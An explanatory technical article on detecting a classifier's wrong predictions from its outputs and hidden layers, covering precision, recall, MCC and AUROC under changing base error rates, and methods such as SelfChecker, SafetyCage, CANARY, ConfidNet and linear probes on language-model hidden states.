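# Detecting a classifier's errors from its hidden layers, and balancing precision against recall when no oracle exists

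## What an error detector does and how it is scored

An error detector is a model that predicts whether another model's prediction is wrong. The other model is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might sort photographs into 37 breeds of cat and dog, skin lesions into seven diagnoses, or card payments into fraudulent and genuine. Classifiers make mistakes, often with high confidence, and engineers add an error detector to catch some of them before anyone acts on them. Researchers also call error detectors misclassification detectors, failure detectors or runtime monitors.

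An error detector is itself a classifier that labels each prediction "right" or "wrong", so it makes mistakes too. It misses some errors and flags some correct predictions. Much of the subject concerns how many mistakes of each kind a detector makes and how much harm they do.

### Inside a classifier

Most classifiers in this field are neural networks. A network takes a list of numbers as input (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple curved function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network correctly classifies most labelled examples, which are inputs whose true class is already recorded.

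A network's hidden features are the numbers it computes in the layers between its input and its output. During training, they come to represent whatever helps separate the classes, without anyone deciding in advance what each one should stand for.

The last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into output probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. The class with the largest probability is the prediction. *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, by Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, gives a small example of a network that classifies handwritten digits. It has two hidden layers and ten outputs, one per digit, and classifies 97% of 1,000 unseen images correctly.

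A classifier's top probability can be much higher than its chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average top probability of 91%. On a standard set of small colour photographs, wrong predictions had an average top probability of 80%. But they also found that wrong predictions tend to have lower top probabilities than right ones, so the top probability can still help detect errors. Known as the maximum softmax probability, it became the field's simplest confidence score. The most basic error detector flags any prediction whose score falls below a cut-off. A more elaborate detector is a trained model that takes as input all the output probabilities, the hidden features, or both.

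### Predict, flag, act

After the classifier makes a prediction, the detector computes an error score and flags the prediction as wrong if the score is above a threshold. When a prediction is flagged, a person reviews the case, the system withholds its answer, or a rule replaces the answer with another one.

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) describes a system of the last kind, tested on images including pet breeds and skin lesions. Its detector uses only the classifier's output probabilities. When the detector flags a prediction, another model predicts whether the mistake is a serious one, such as taking a cat for a dog. If so, the system switches to the most probable breed of the other species. The switch can correct a wrong answer, but if the flag was false, it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and the system does not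 detect the new error.

### Why there is no oracle

An oracle is a source that always gives the correct answer for an input, so it can be used to check whether a prediction is right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the perfect monitor as one that flags exactly those inputs on which the classifier's answer differs from the oracle's. This monitor can't be used in practice, because anyone who had the oracle wouldn't need the classifier.

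Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists finding an oracle among the key problems in testing learned systems, because testers can't judge whether a bug exists without one. The usual substitutes are poor. According to *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021), companies pay outside firms to label examples by hand, which can be expensive, and some researchers hold that the end user is the only possible oracle.

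To train the detector, developers run the classifier on stored examples with recorded answers and mark each prediction right or wrong. The detector learns from these marks as labels. Once the system is live, developers can't mark its predictions this way because new inputs have no recorded answers.

Labels do not always stop permanently. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, after a delay, or never. Delay is common. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that a bank confirms a fraud only after the dispute is resolved, a diagnosis has to wait for laboratory results, and a loan default shows up months after the decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait a blind period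 and lists substitutes for the missing labels, including disagreement between several models on the same case. Such disagreement suggests an error but does not confirm one.

In other settings, the true outcome is known for only some cases, and the system's own decisions determine which. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge can observe reoffending only among released defendants. In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive examination. An error detector easily creates the same problem. If people review only flagged predictions, they learn how many flags were false but nothing about the errors the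 detector missed. A random audit avoids this bias because its cases are drawn without regard to the prediction and so represent the whole stream, but labeling them costs money.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions and 1,000 of them are wrong, a base error rate of 10%. The detector catches 60% of the wrong predictions and flags 2% of the right ones. (The rates are realistic: they resemble the published figures for SelfChecker, a detector that reads hidden layers.) Every prediction then falls into one of four groups:

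- 600 true flags: wrong predictions that the detector flags.
- 400 missed errors: wrong predictions that it passes.
- 180 false flags: right predictions that it flags.
- 8,820 correct passes: right predictions that it passes.

Recall is the share of wrong predictions that the detector flags, 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct predictions that it flags, 180 out of 9,000, or 2%. Some authors instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, or 98%. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, 600 out of 780, or 77%.

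Recall and precision have the same numerator, the number of errors correctly flagged, but recall divides it by the number of errors and precision by the number of flags. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that recall is conditional on the true outcome, which is unknown at the time of prediction, whereas precision is conditional on the model's output, which is all that is available then. An operator looking at a flag wants to know the probability that it is correct, which is the precision. Whether a precision of 77% is good enough depends on the break-even precision, above which acting on flags corrects more predictions than it spoils.

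Plain accuracy is a bad summary of how well an error detector works, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90% here. This detector scores 94.2%, judging 9,420 of the 10,000 predictions correctly.

Two other measures try to do better with a single number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as twice the true flags divided by twice the true flags plus the false flags and the missed errors: 1,200 / 1,780, or 0.67. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between "flagged" and "wrong" over all the predictions. It runs from −1 through 0, for no association, to 1 for perfect agreement. With TP for true flags, FN for missed errors, FP for false flags and TN for correct passes, the formula is

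MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

and the example gives 0.65.

Specialists disagree about F1 and MCC. Johnsen and colleagues recommend MCC for error detectors because it is high only when precision, recall, specificity and the share of unflagged predictions that are correct are all high. Van Calster and colleagues find MCC hard to interpret, but they criticize F1 more strongly because it ignores correct predictions that were left unflagged and changes when the two classes are swapped. For example, if we score the same detector on how well it identifies correct predictions instead of errors, its F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.97 with the same flags, while its MCC stays at 0.65. Neither measure accounts for the harm done by a false flag or a missed error, so anyone deciding whether to act on flags still needs precision and recall separately.

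All of these figures are for a single threshold, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random wrong prediction gets a higher error score than a random right one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example contains 9 million such pairs (1,000 wrong times 9,000 right). Calculating the exact AUROC would require every prediction's score, but the flags alone give a rough value. In 58.8% of pairs, the detector flags the wrong prediction and passes the right one. In another 40.4%, it flags both or neither, and each of these ties counts as half. The estimate is therefore 0.588 + 0.404/2 = 0.79. The full scores would usually give a higher value, because they would rank the wrong prediction above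 the right one in many of the tied pairs.

### The same detector with fewer errors to find

Now suppose the classifier is better and only 100 of its 10,000 predictions are wrong. The detector still catches 60% of the wrong predictions and flags 2% of the right ones.

| | 1,000 wrong | 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 600 | 60 |
| Missed errors | 400 | 40 |
| False flags | 180 | 198 |
| Correct passes | 8,820 | 9,702 |
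| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 77% | 23% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| MCC | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| AUROC, from flags alone | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Precision has dropped from 77% to 23%, so more than three in four flags are now false. AUROC has not changed, and accuracy has risen.

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of an error before any flag, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. Only that ratio depends on the detector, and here it is 60% / 2% = 30. If the classifier makes one wrong prediction for every nine right ones, the odds are 30 to 9, a precision of 77%. If it makes one for every 99 right ones, the odds are 30 to 99, a precision of 23%. To get back to 77% at the lower base error rate without losing recall, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.18%.

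*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a worked example in which precision falls from 94.4% to 47.2% when the class of interest shrinks from half of the cases to a twentieth, while AUROC stays at 0.934. Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, report a similar fall in a service they run that searches satellite radar images for internal waves in the ocean. Their classifier had a precision of 0.794 on a test set with equal numbers of wave and no-wave scenes, but 0.192 in operation, where about one scene in twenty holds a wave. The odds rule predicts a fall to about 0.17, so the base rate accounts for essentially all of the fall.

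In actual error detection, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly, the precision averaged over all levels of recall) can even rank two tasks in opposite orders. Using the maximum softmax probability to detect errors, Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 97% on handwritten digits and 87% on a hard set of photographs in 100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 48% on the digits and 62% on the photographs. It was higher on the photographs, despite the lower AUROC, because the classifier erred on 20.7% of them, compared with 1.7% of the digits.

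Van Calster and colleagues say AUROC isn't misleading, because it measures how well the scores separate two groups and was never meant to reflect costs or usefulness. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) also defends it, on the grounds that it has the same probabilistic meaning at any base rate. They are right about what AUROC means, and its independence from the base rate is useful for comparing detectors. For the same reason, an operator can't use AUROC to predict what share of flags will be false. Precision can be used for this, provided that the base error rate in use matches the one in the test.

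The table holds recall and the false-positive rate fixed. But when a classifier improves, the errors that remain may well be the ones that are hard to detect. Recall would then fall as well, and precision would be below 23%.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

Error detection differs from out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike the training data, but the two overlap because classifiers do worse on such inputs. Both should flag any input from a class the classifier does not know, since a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will be wrong about an airplane. When the class is known, a classifier can still be right about an unusual input or wrong about one that resembles the training data.

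A classifier can be right on an unfamiliar input. Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs and found that at a moderate setting the classifier still got 80% of them right, down from 94%. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would discard four correct answers for each wrong one, so its precision as an error detector on those photographs would be 20%.

A classifier can also be wrong on a familiar input. One network in the same study misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. The study also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs and measured how well it found errors. Even in the tests with unknown classes, which suit such a detector best, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, and all the errors it missed were on ordinary images. It did worse on distorted images and on images altered to fool the classifier.

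A network's hidden features may not reveal that an input belongs to an unfamiliar class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard measure of distance in its hidden features separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

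The distinction determines which labels a detector should be trained and scored on. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) separate a "failure label", which marks whether the classifier was wrong, from an "outlier label", which marks whether the input was unusual. They object that many researchers present a method as a way to catch failures but score it against outlier labels. In their example, a classifier that tells apes from bears meets a breed of ape absent from its training data. They argue that whether such a picture counts as an outlier is highly subjective, while the failure label depends only on whether the classifier correctly answered "ape".

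## Training a detector on a network's hidden layers

An error detector should learn from labelled predictions on examples that the classifier did not see in training. A network gets most of its training examples right, often with unduly high confidence, so these examples contain few errors to learn from and give a misleading picture of how the network behaves on new inputs.

### Collecting enough errors

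A classifier can make far more errors on new inputs than on those it was trained on. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It classified 95.56% of its training images correctly but only 65.96% of images it had not seen. A thousand training images would therefore give a detector about 44 errors to learn from, and a thousand new images about 340.

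In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) set data aside to train the error detector. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, using 30,000 to train the classifier, 10,000 to train the detector and 10,000 to tune both. They kept the 10,000 test images for the final score. Training on fewer images lowered the classifier's accuracy slightly, to 90.4% from the 92.5% reported for the full training set. At that accuracy, the classifier would make roughly 960 errors on the detector's 10,000 training images.

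Holding out data does not always help. Corbière and colleagues trained their detector, ConfidNet, once on the classifier's training images and once on a held-out tenth of the data. The held-out version did worse in five of six tests. With one network on handwritten digits, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors fell from 57% to 33%. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 0.17 points. The digit classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both training and new images, so the small held-out set contained no more errors than the much larger training set.

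ConfidNet may also tolerate a shortage of errors better than most detectors, because it learns to predict a probability instead of a right-or-wrong label. But Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) compared it with their own detector in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* and attributed its weaker results to overfitting to training data with few wrong predictions. It is safest to count the errors in the held-out set before relying on it. Collecting 1,000 errors takes 10,000 labelled examples if the classifier errs on 10% of new inputs, and 50,000 if it errs on 2%.

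When errors are rare, a detector can achieve a low training loss by labeling nearly every prediction correct. Training can counter this by giving each error more weight. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains detectors for robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and multiplies the loss on failures by the ratio of non-failure to failure examples. This weighting inflates the detector's scores. If one prediction in ten is wrong, each error gets a weight of 9, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to an error probability of only 10%. The scores can still rank predictions, but developers have to choose the threshold on unweighted data.

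Another way to get more errors is to make the task harder. The robots in the same study succeeded at most tasks in one standard collection, so Podolinsky and colleagues added tasks from a companion collection to get enough failures. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, first trained a detector on an image classifier's natural errors. Later stages added images that were rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted by up to a tenth of their width or overlaid with noise, and then images altered to fool the classifier. Half of the examples in the last stage were natural.

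A detector trained on altered images may learn to recognize the alteration instead of the classifier's errors. If the classifier fails on most rotated images and succeeds on most upright ones, a detector of rotation will look like a good detector of errors. It will flag correct predictions on unusual inputs and miss errors on ordinary ones. Developers can reduce this risk by including altered images that the classifier gets right, and can check for it by scoring the detector only on natural errors.

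### Splits and shortcuts

Many datasets contain groups of related items, such as frames from one video or several answers to one question. If a group is split between the training and test sets, the detector can do well by recognizing near-copies, and its test score will be too high. Arunan J takes natural errors for both training and evaluation from the CIFAR-10 validation set, which would inflate the scores if any image were used for both.

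A bad train-test split can also push the score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) studies a probe that predicts whether a passage contradicts what a language model has memorized. The dataset has two versions of each example, one with a contradiction and one without. When a random split separated the two, the test item's closest match in the training set had the opposite label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, about half of what guessing would achieve. Keeping both versions in the same set raised that layer's accuracy to 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. The scores from the random split would therefore have been useless for choosing a layer.

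The remedy is to split the data by group. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) puts all of a language model's attempts at one mathematics problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. Podolinsky and colleagues hold out whole tasks, and in one test every task that requires a particular skill, such as stacking objects, to measure how the detector performs on unfamiliar tasks. Preprocessing can also leak information about the test items. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) rescales and compresses the hidden features before training a probe, and avoids this leak by fitting both steps on the training data alone.

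Even with a clean split, a feature may reveal the label. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. The identifier alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the language models. A detector could reach that score by memorizing a list of identifiers, but it would be of little use on identifiers not in the list.

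A detector can also rely on subtler shortcuts, such as length and difficulty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a language model's program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gives an AUROC of 0.657, since the model's success varies with it. The study therefore removes the part of each hidden feature that a linear fit on length can predict, and a probe trained on the remainder still reaches 0.881. Subhnil and colleagues make a harder comparison, against a model given only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the reasoning backtracks. That model reaches 0.77 to 0.78, close to the 0.81 of a detector trained on hidden features.

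A detector can legitimately use prompt length, since it is available when the system is in use. But measuring prompt length doesn't require hidden layers, and a detector that relies on it will go wrong if users start writing longer prompts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether a probe can pick the best of several candidate answers to the same question, so the difficulty of the question can't help it choose.

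### Density: SelfChecker

SelfChecker (Xiao et al., 2021) detects errors by comparing an input's hidden features with those of the training examples, layer by layer, and also proposes a correction. It builds on an earlier finding that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in a hidden layer but then outputs a wrong one. Later work has changed or replaced parts of SelfChecker.

Its main tool is the kernel density estimate, which turns a set of points into a smooth curve that is high where the points are crowded. The method places a small bell curve on every point and averages the curves. For m points x₁ to xₘ on a line, the density at x is

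f(x) = (1/mh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

where K is the bell curve and h its width. A large h blurs the estimate, and a small one leaves a spike at each point. SelfChecker does the same with many features at once. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take the training images of one class, record their features in every layer, and fit one density per layer. Repeat for every class. To save work, average each convolutional feature map into a single number and drop features that hardly vary.
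2. For a new image, find the class with the highest density in each layer. This is the layer's inferred class.
3. Choose which layers to trust. For each class, take the validation images to which the classifier gave that answer, try every combination of layers, and keep the combination whose majority vote detects errors with the highest F1.
4. In use, look up the layers chosen for the classifier's answer. If at least half of them infer a different class, raise a provisional flag.
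5. Work out an alternative label. Each class gets a score: the share of layers that infer it, times a weight based on how often it was the true class in similar validation cases. A second search chooses the layers for each class.
6. If the alternative is the same as the classifier's answer, withdraw the flag. If step 4 raised no flag, run a similar check and raise one if the alternative differs.

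Xiao and colleagues illustrate the vote with a network that has three convolutional layers and classifies handwritten digits. Given a picture of a 6, the network outputs "1", while its layers infer 1, 6 and 6. If step 3 selected all three layers, two of the three inferred classes differ from the output, so SelfChecker raises a provisional flag. If step 3 selected only the first layer, SelfChecker misses the error. Given a picture of a 3, the network outputs "3" and the layers infer 3, 3 and 2, so a vote of all three raises no flag.

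The alternative label for the 6 depends on the weights. Suppose SelfChecker provisionally flags 50 of the validation images that the classifier labels 1. Ten are really 1s, twenty are 7s, eight are 6s and twelve are other digits. Suppose also that the layers chosen for each class infer it correctly 90% of the time, or 80% for the 1s. The weight for 6 is its count times this accuracy, divided by the 40 flagged errors, or 8 × 0.9 / 40 = 0.18. The weight for 7 is 0.45. For 1, the classifier's own answer, the divisor is all 50 flagged images, so the weight is 10 × 0.8 / 50 = 0.16. If all three layers vote on every class, 6 scores 2/3 × 0.18 = 0.12 and 1 scores 1/3 × 0.16 = 0.05. Despite its large weight, 7 scores 0 because no layer infers it. SelfChecker therefore keeps the flag and proposes 6.

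Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on four image datasets (handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) with three networks of 8 to 20 layers. Averaged over ten combinations of dataset and network, it flagged 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones, and its F1 was 68.07%, compared with 59.30% for ConfidNet. SelfChecker's recall for individual combinations ranged from 42% on Fashion-MNIST to 84% on CIFAR-100.

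Selecting layers and applying step 6 each made a clear difference. With one network on Fashion-MNIST, a vote of all the layers caught 33% of the errors, while a vote of the selected layers caught 51%. Step 6 mainly removed false flags. With another network on the same pictures, it cut them from 323 to 91 and lost only 26 of 402 correct flags.

The alternative labels were much less successful than the flags. Using them raised the classifiers' accuracy by an average of 0.138 percentage points on the datasets with ten classes and lowered it by 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the labels were right, but this can be calculated from their other figures for one network, ResNet-20. SelfChecker flags a prediction only when its alternative differs, so using the alternative after a false flag turns a correct answer into a wrong one. On Fashion-MNIST, this happened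 to 91 of every 10,000 answers, yet the number of correct answers rose by 6, so the alternative labels must have corrected 97 errors.

| ResNet-20, 10,000 test images | Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions flagged | 376 | 2,468 |
| Correct predictions flagged, all spoiled | 91 | 493 |
| Accuracy before | 92.74% | 69.52% |
| Accuracy after | 92.80% | 68.85% |
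| Wrong predictions corrected | 97 | 426 |
| Share of true flags corrected | 26% | 17% |

These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded averages of three runs, but they still show that most true flags replaced one wrong answer with another. Precision was 81% on Fashion-MNIST and 83% on CIFAR-100, so the loss on CIFAR-100 came from poorer alternatives rather than less precise flags. Xiao and colleagues give two reasons: the right label is harder to find among 100 classes, and the validation set had only 100 images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In their experience, the alternatives help once there are more than 200 validation images per class.

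SelfChecker assumes that the training and validation images resemble those it will be used on, and it has less information to use in a network with few layers. It also requires a lot of computation. An exhaustive search over 16 layers tests 65,535 combinations per class, and one over 20 layers tests more than a million. Checking one image took 35 milliseconds on average, compared with about 1 millisecond for ConfidNet.

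A follow-up by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, keeps SelfChecker's flags but changes the source of the alternative label. The new version, SelfChecker++, uses an image generator to produce a cleaner version of each flagged image and runs the classifier on that version. On test sets that included images altered to fool the classifier, average accuracy was 69.57%, compared with 51.20% for the original SelfChecker and 48.68% for the classifiers alone. Generating the new image raised the checking time to between 68 and 259 milliseconds, depending on the network.

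In the follow-up, the detector flagged 63.10% of wrong predictions and 5.77% of correct ones. The increase over the earlier results comes from two added combinations rather than a less cautious detector, since the figures for the original ten are unchanged. The main contributor is a small network on CIFAR-100, which was right only 44% of the time and had 48% of its correct predictions flagged.

Other methods check inputs against conditions or rules instead of using densities. DeepInfer, the method in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024), works backwards from the output through the network's weights to derive conditions that a trustworthy input should satisfy. It was 3.27 times faster than SelfChecker at runtime. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) compares DeepInfer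 and SelfChecker with Prophecy, which extracts rules from a layer's features. Prophecy accepts inputs that satisfy a rule for correct behavior and flags those that satisfy a rule for incorrect behavior.

### Distance to training examples

A simpler approach is to measure how far an input's hidden features lie from those of the training examples in the predicted class. The farther away they are, the more suspicious the prediction. This requires no examples of errors for training, although developers still need some to set the threshold for flagging a prediction.

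The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the center of a group, allowing for how much the group varies in each direction. For a feature vector z and a group with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its square is

U = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With a single feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. A value 0.3 away from the mean gives 9 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.09 if it is 1.

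*SafetyCage* (Johnsen and Remonato) fits a mean and covariance for each class to the hidden features of correctly classified training examples. For a new input, it computes the distance U from the predicted class and converts it into a p-value, the probability that a correctly classified example would lie at least that far out. It flags the prediction if the p-value is below a cut-off. The method can use one layer or combine the p-values from several.

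The detector was tested on a digit classifier that got 196 of 10,000 test images wrong. The best version used only the last hidden layer. It caught 117 of the errors, a recall of 60%. It also flagged 526 correct predictions, which were only 5.4% of all correct predictions but brought precision down to 18%.

The standard formula for converting U into a p-value assumes that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, which they did not. The cut-off that gave the best balance was about 2 in 100 billion. With normally distributed features, SafetyCage would almost never have flagged a correct prediction at that cut-off, but it flagged one in nineteen. Johnsen and Remonato also took p-values directly from the distances observed among training examples, which does not require the assumption, but the results were about the same. They suspect that Mahalanobis distance itself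 does not separate right from wrong predictions well enough.

SafetyCage did about as well as random guessing when the classifier was poor. In that test, the same kind of network was right on only 49% of CIFAR-10 images. Distance helps detect errors only if correct predictions form a compact group and errors fall outside it, but here the two overlapped completely.

Nearest-neighbor methods do not assume that features are normally distributed. One such method, Trust Score, divides the input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. A ratio below 1 means that the input is closer to another class. Corbière and colleagues later used Trust Score as a baseline and found that it worked well with a small network on handwritten digits but poorly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is probably because distances become less informative as the number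 of features grows, since all points tend to be far apart.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) argues that ordinary distances in feature space carry largely the same information as the maximum softmax probability, because both depend on how well the features separate the classes. Its detector, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training examples vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new input to its 100th nearest neighbor among correctly classified training examples of the predicted class.

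CANARY then expresses this distance as a percentile among correct validation examples, does the same for the softmax probability, and combines the two:

S = w ln(s_m) + (1 − w) ln(s_r)

Here s_m is the softmax percentile, s_r is the distance percentile, and w is a weight chosen on validation data. Both percentiles are defined so that low values are suspicious. If w is 0.8, a prediction with a softmax percentile of 0.4 and an ordinary distance percentile of 0.5 scores −0.87. If its distance percentile were 0.02 instead, it would score −1.52 and be more likely to fall below the threshold. Because the method uses the 100th neighbor, it needs at least 100 correctly classified training examples in every class.

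Nearest-neighbor detectors have to store those examples and search them for each new input. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the size and running time of three detectors on their robot data. One based on Euclidean distance took up 3 gigabytes and needed 369 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor. A Mahalanobis detector took up 302 megabytes and needed 5 milliseconds, and their own trained network took up 26.5 megabytes and needed less than 1 millisecond.

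Distance detectors also did badly on unfamiliar tasks. In these tests, they scored each step by whether its features were closer to those of failed or successful training steps. On a measure of early detection from 0 to 100, the Mahalanobis detector scored 71 on new attempts at familiar tasks, slightly above the trained network's 68. When the tasks required a skill absent from training, its score fell to 16 and the trained network's to 39. A new skill shifts all the features, so their distance from the training examples is a poor predictor of whether the robot is about to fail.

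### Probes and small networks

Instead of choosing a measure of distance in advance, developers can train a model on right-or-wrong labels and let it find the pattern. The simplest such model is a linear probe, which multiplies each hidden feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of error:

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of hidden features, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains its probe by minimizing

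L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (1/2C) ‖w‖²

over N examples, with y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a right one. The first part penalizes confident mistakes. If the answer is wrong, a predicted error probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.3. The second part discourages large weights, and a smaller C discourages them more.

This second part matters because language models have thousands of features per layer, while labelled errors are scarce. The study of code correctness has 2,560 features and 444 programming tasks. With more features than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trains on 100 mathematics problems and sets C to 0.1. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* instead compresses 2,048 features to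 16 before fitting the probe.

A linear probe uses a weighted sum to separate errors from correct answers. Small neural networks and decision trees can find more complicated patterns. Chen and colleagues first train a linear probe at each of 17 points in an image classifier to predict the image's class. They then train a second model on the ten outputs of every probe, 170 numbers in all, to predict whether the classifier is right. The second model can learn, for instance, that an answer is doubtful when the probes in the middle layers predict another class.

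ConfidNet is a five-layer network that takes the classifier's last hidden layer as input. Corbière and colleagues train it to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, which is known for training examples but not for new inputs. The classifier must be right if this probability is above 1/2, since no other class can have a higher one, and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Between these values, the classifier could be right or wrong. For example, if there are three classes and the true class has a probability of 0.45, the classifier is right when the other two have 0.35 and 0.20, but wrong when they have 0.48 and 0.07.

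The loss is the average squared difference between ConfidNet's output and the true-class probability. Corbière and colleagues also trained the same network to predict whether the classifier was right or wrong. This lowered the area under the precision-recall curve for errors from 49.9% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10, with a similar gap on street scenes. They suggest that a probability carries more information per example than a right-or-wrong label, which helps when errors are few. The advantage is small, and right-or-wrong labels are available even when the classifier's probabilities are not.

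In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own hidden features in every layer, so developers also have to choose which token's features to use. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Developers can then skip an attempt that will probably fail, which saves compute. But all answers to the same prompt get the same score.

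*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* takes its features from the last token of the finished reasoning, and *LUMOS* (2026) takes them from the last token of the question and answer together. These positions come after the answer, so the features can reflect errors in it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* averages over all tokens, which avoids relying on a single position but may dilute the signal from a mistake in one place.

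To choose the layer, researchers usually train one probe per layer and compare them. *LUMOS* keeps the probe with the highest AUROC on a development set. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* splits its training problems into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. In both cases the winning layer's score is partly luck because it is the best of many, so measuring the probe's true performance requires fresh examples. Small mistakes in preparing the text can also affect the results. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a duplicated start-of-text marker left a probe at chance level on one model, and removing the duplicate changed both the best layer and the score.

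Probes take little compute to run. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector, a small recurrent network, trains in about seven seconds and adds 0.12 milliseconds to each step on a graphics processor. Labels are usually the main expense, although Podolinsky and colleagues had an AI model label their robot videos for about one cent per failed attempt.

A trained detector learns whatever separates the labels it gets, which may not be what its developers wanted. Podolinsky and colleagues wanted to predict a robot's failures before they happened. If every moment of a failed attempt is labeled a failure, the detector learns what the robot looks like after it has failed, for example by dropping a cup. They therefore cut off each failed attempt at the moment of failure and trained only on what came before. On their largest set of tasks, this gave earlier warnings than three other ways of labeling.

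Subhnil and colleagues found a related problem in language models. They trained a detector to predict whether the final answer was right, then sorted the wrong answers by cause. In the larger of their two models, the detector missed 47% of errors where the reasoning could still have reached the right answer, but 81% of those where a single step had made the right answer practically unreachable. A second detector, trained on the same hidden features with different labels and a different procedure, scored the two kinds of error in the opposite order. A detector can therefore miss most errors of one kind without this showing in a single recall figure.

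### Following features from layer to layer

The last group of detectors tracks how the features change from layer to layer. An error may show up in these changes even if no single layer looks unusual.

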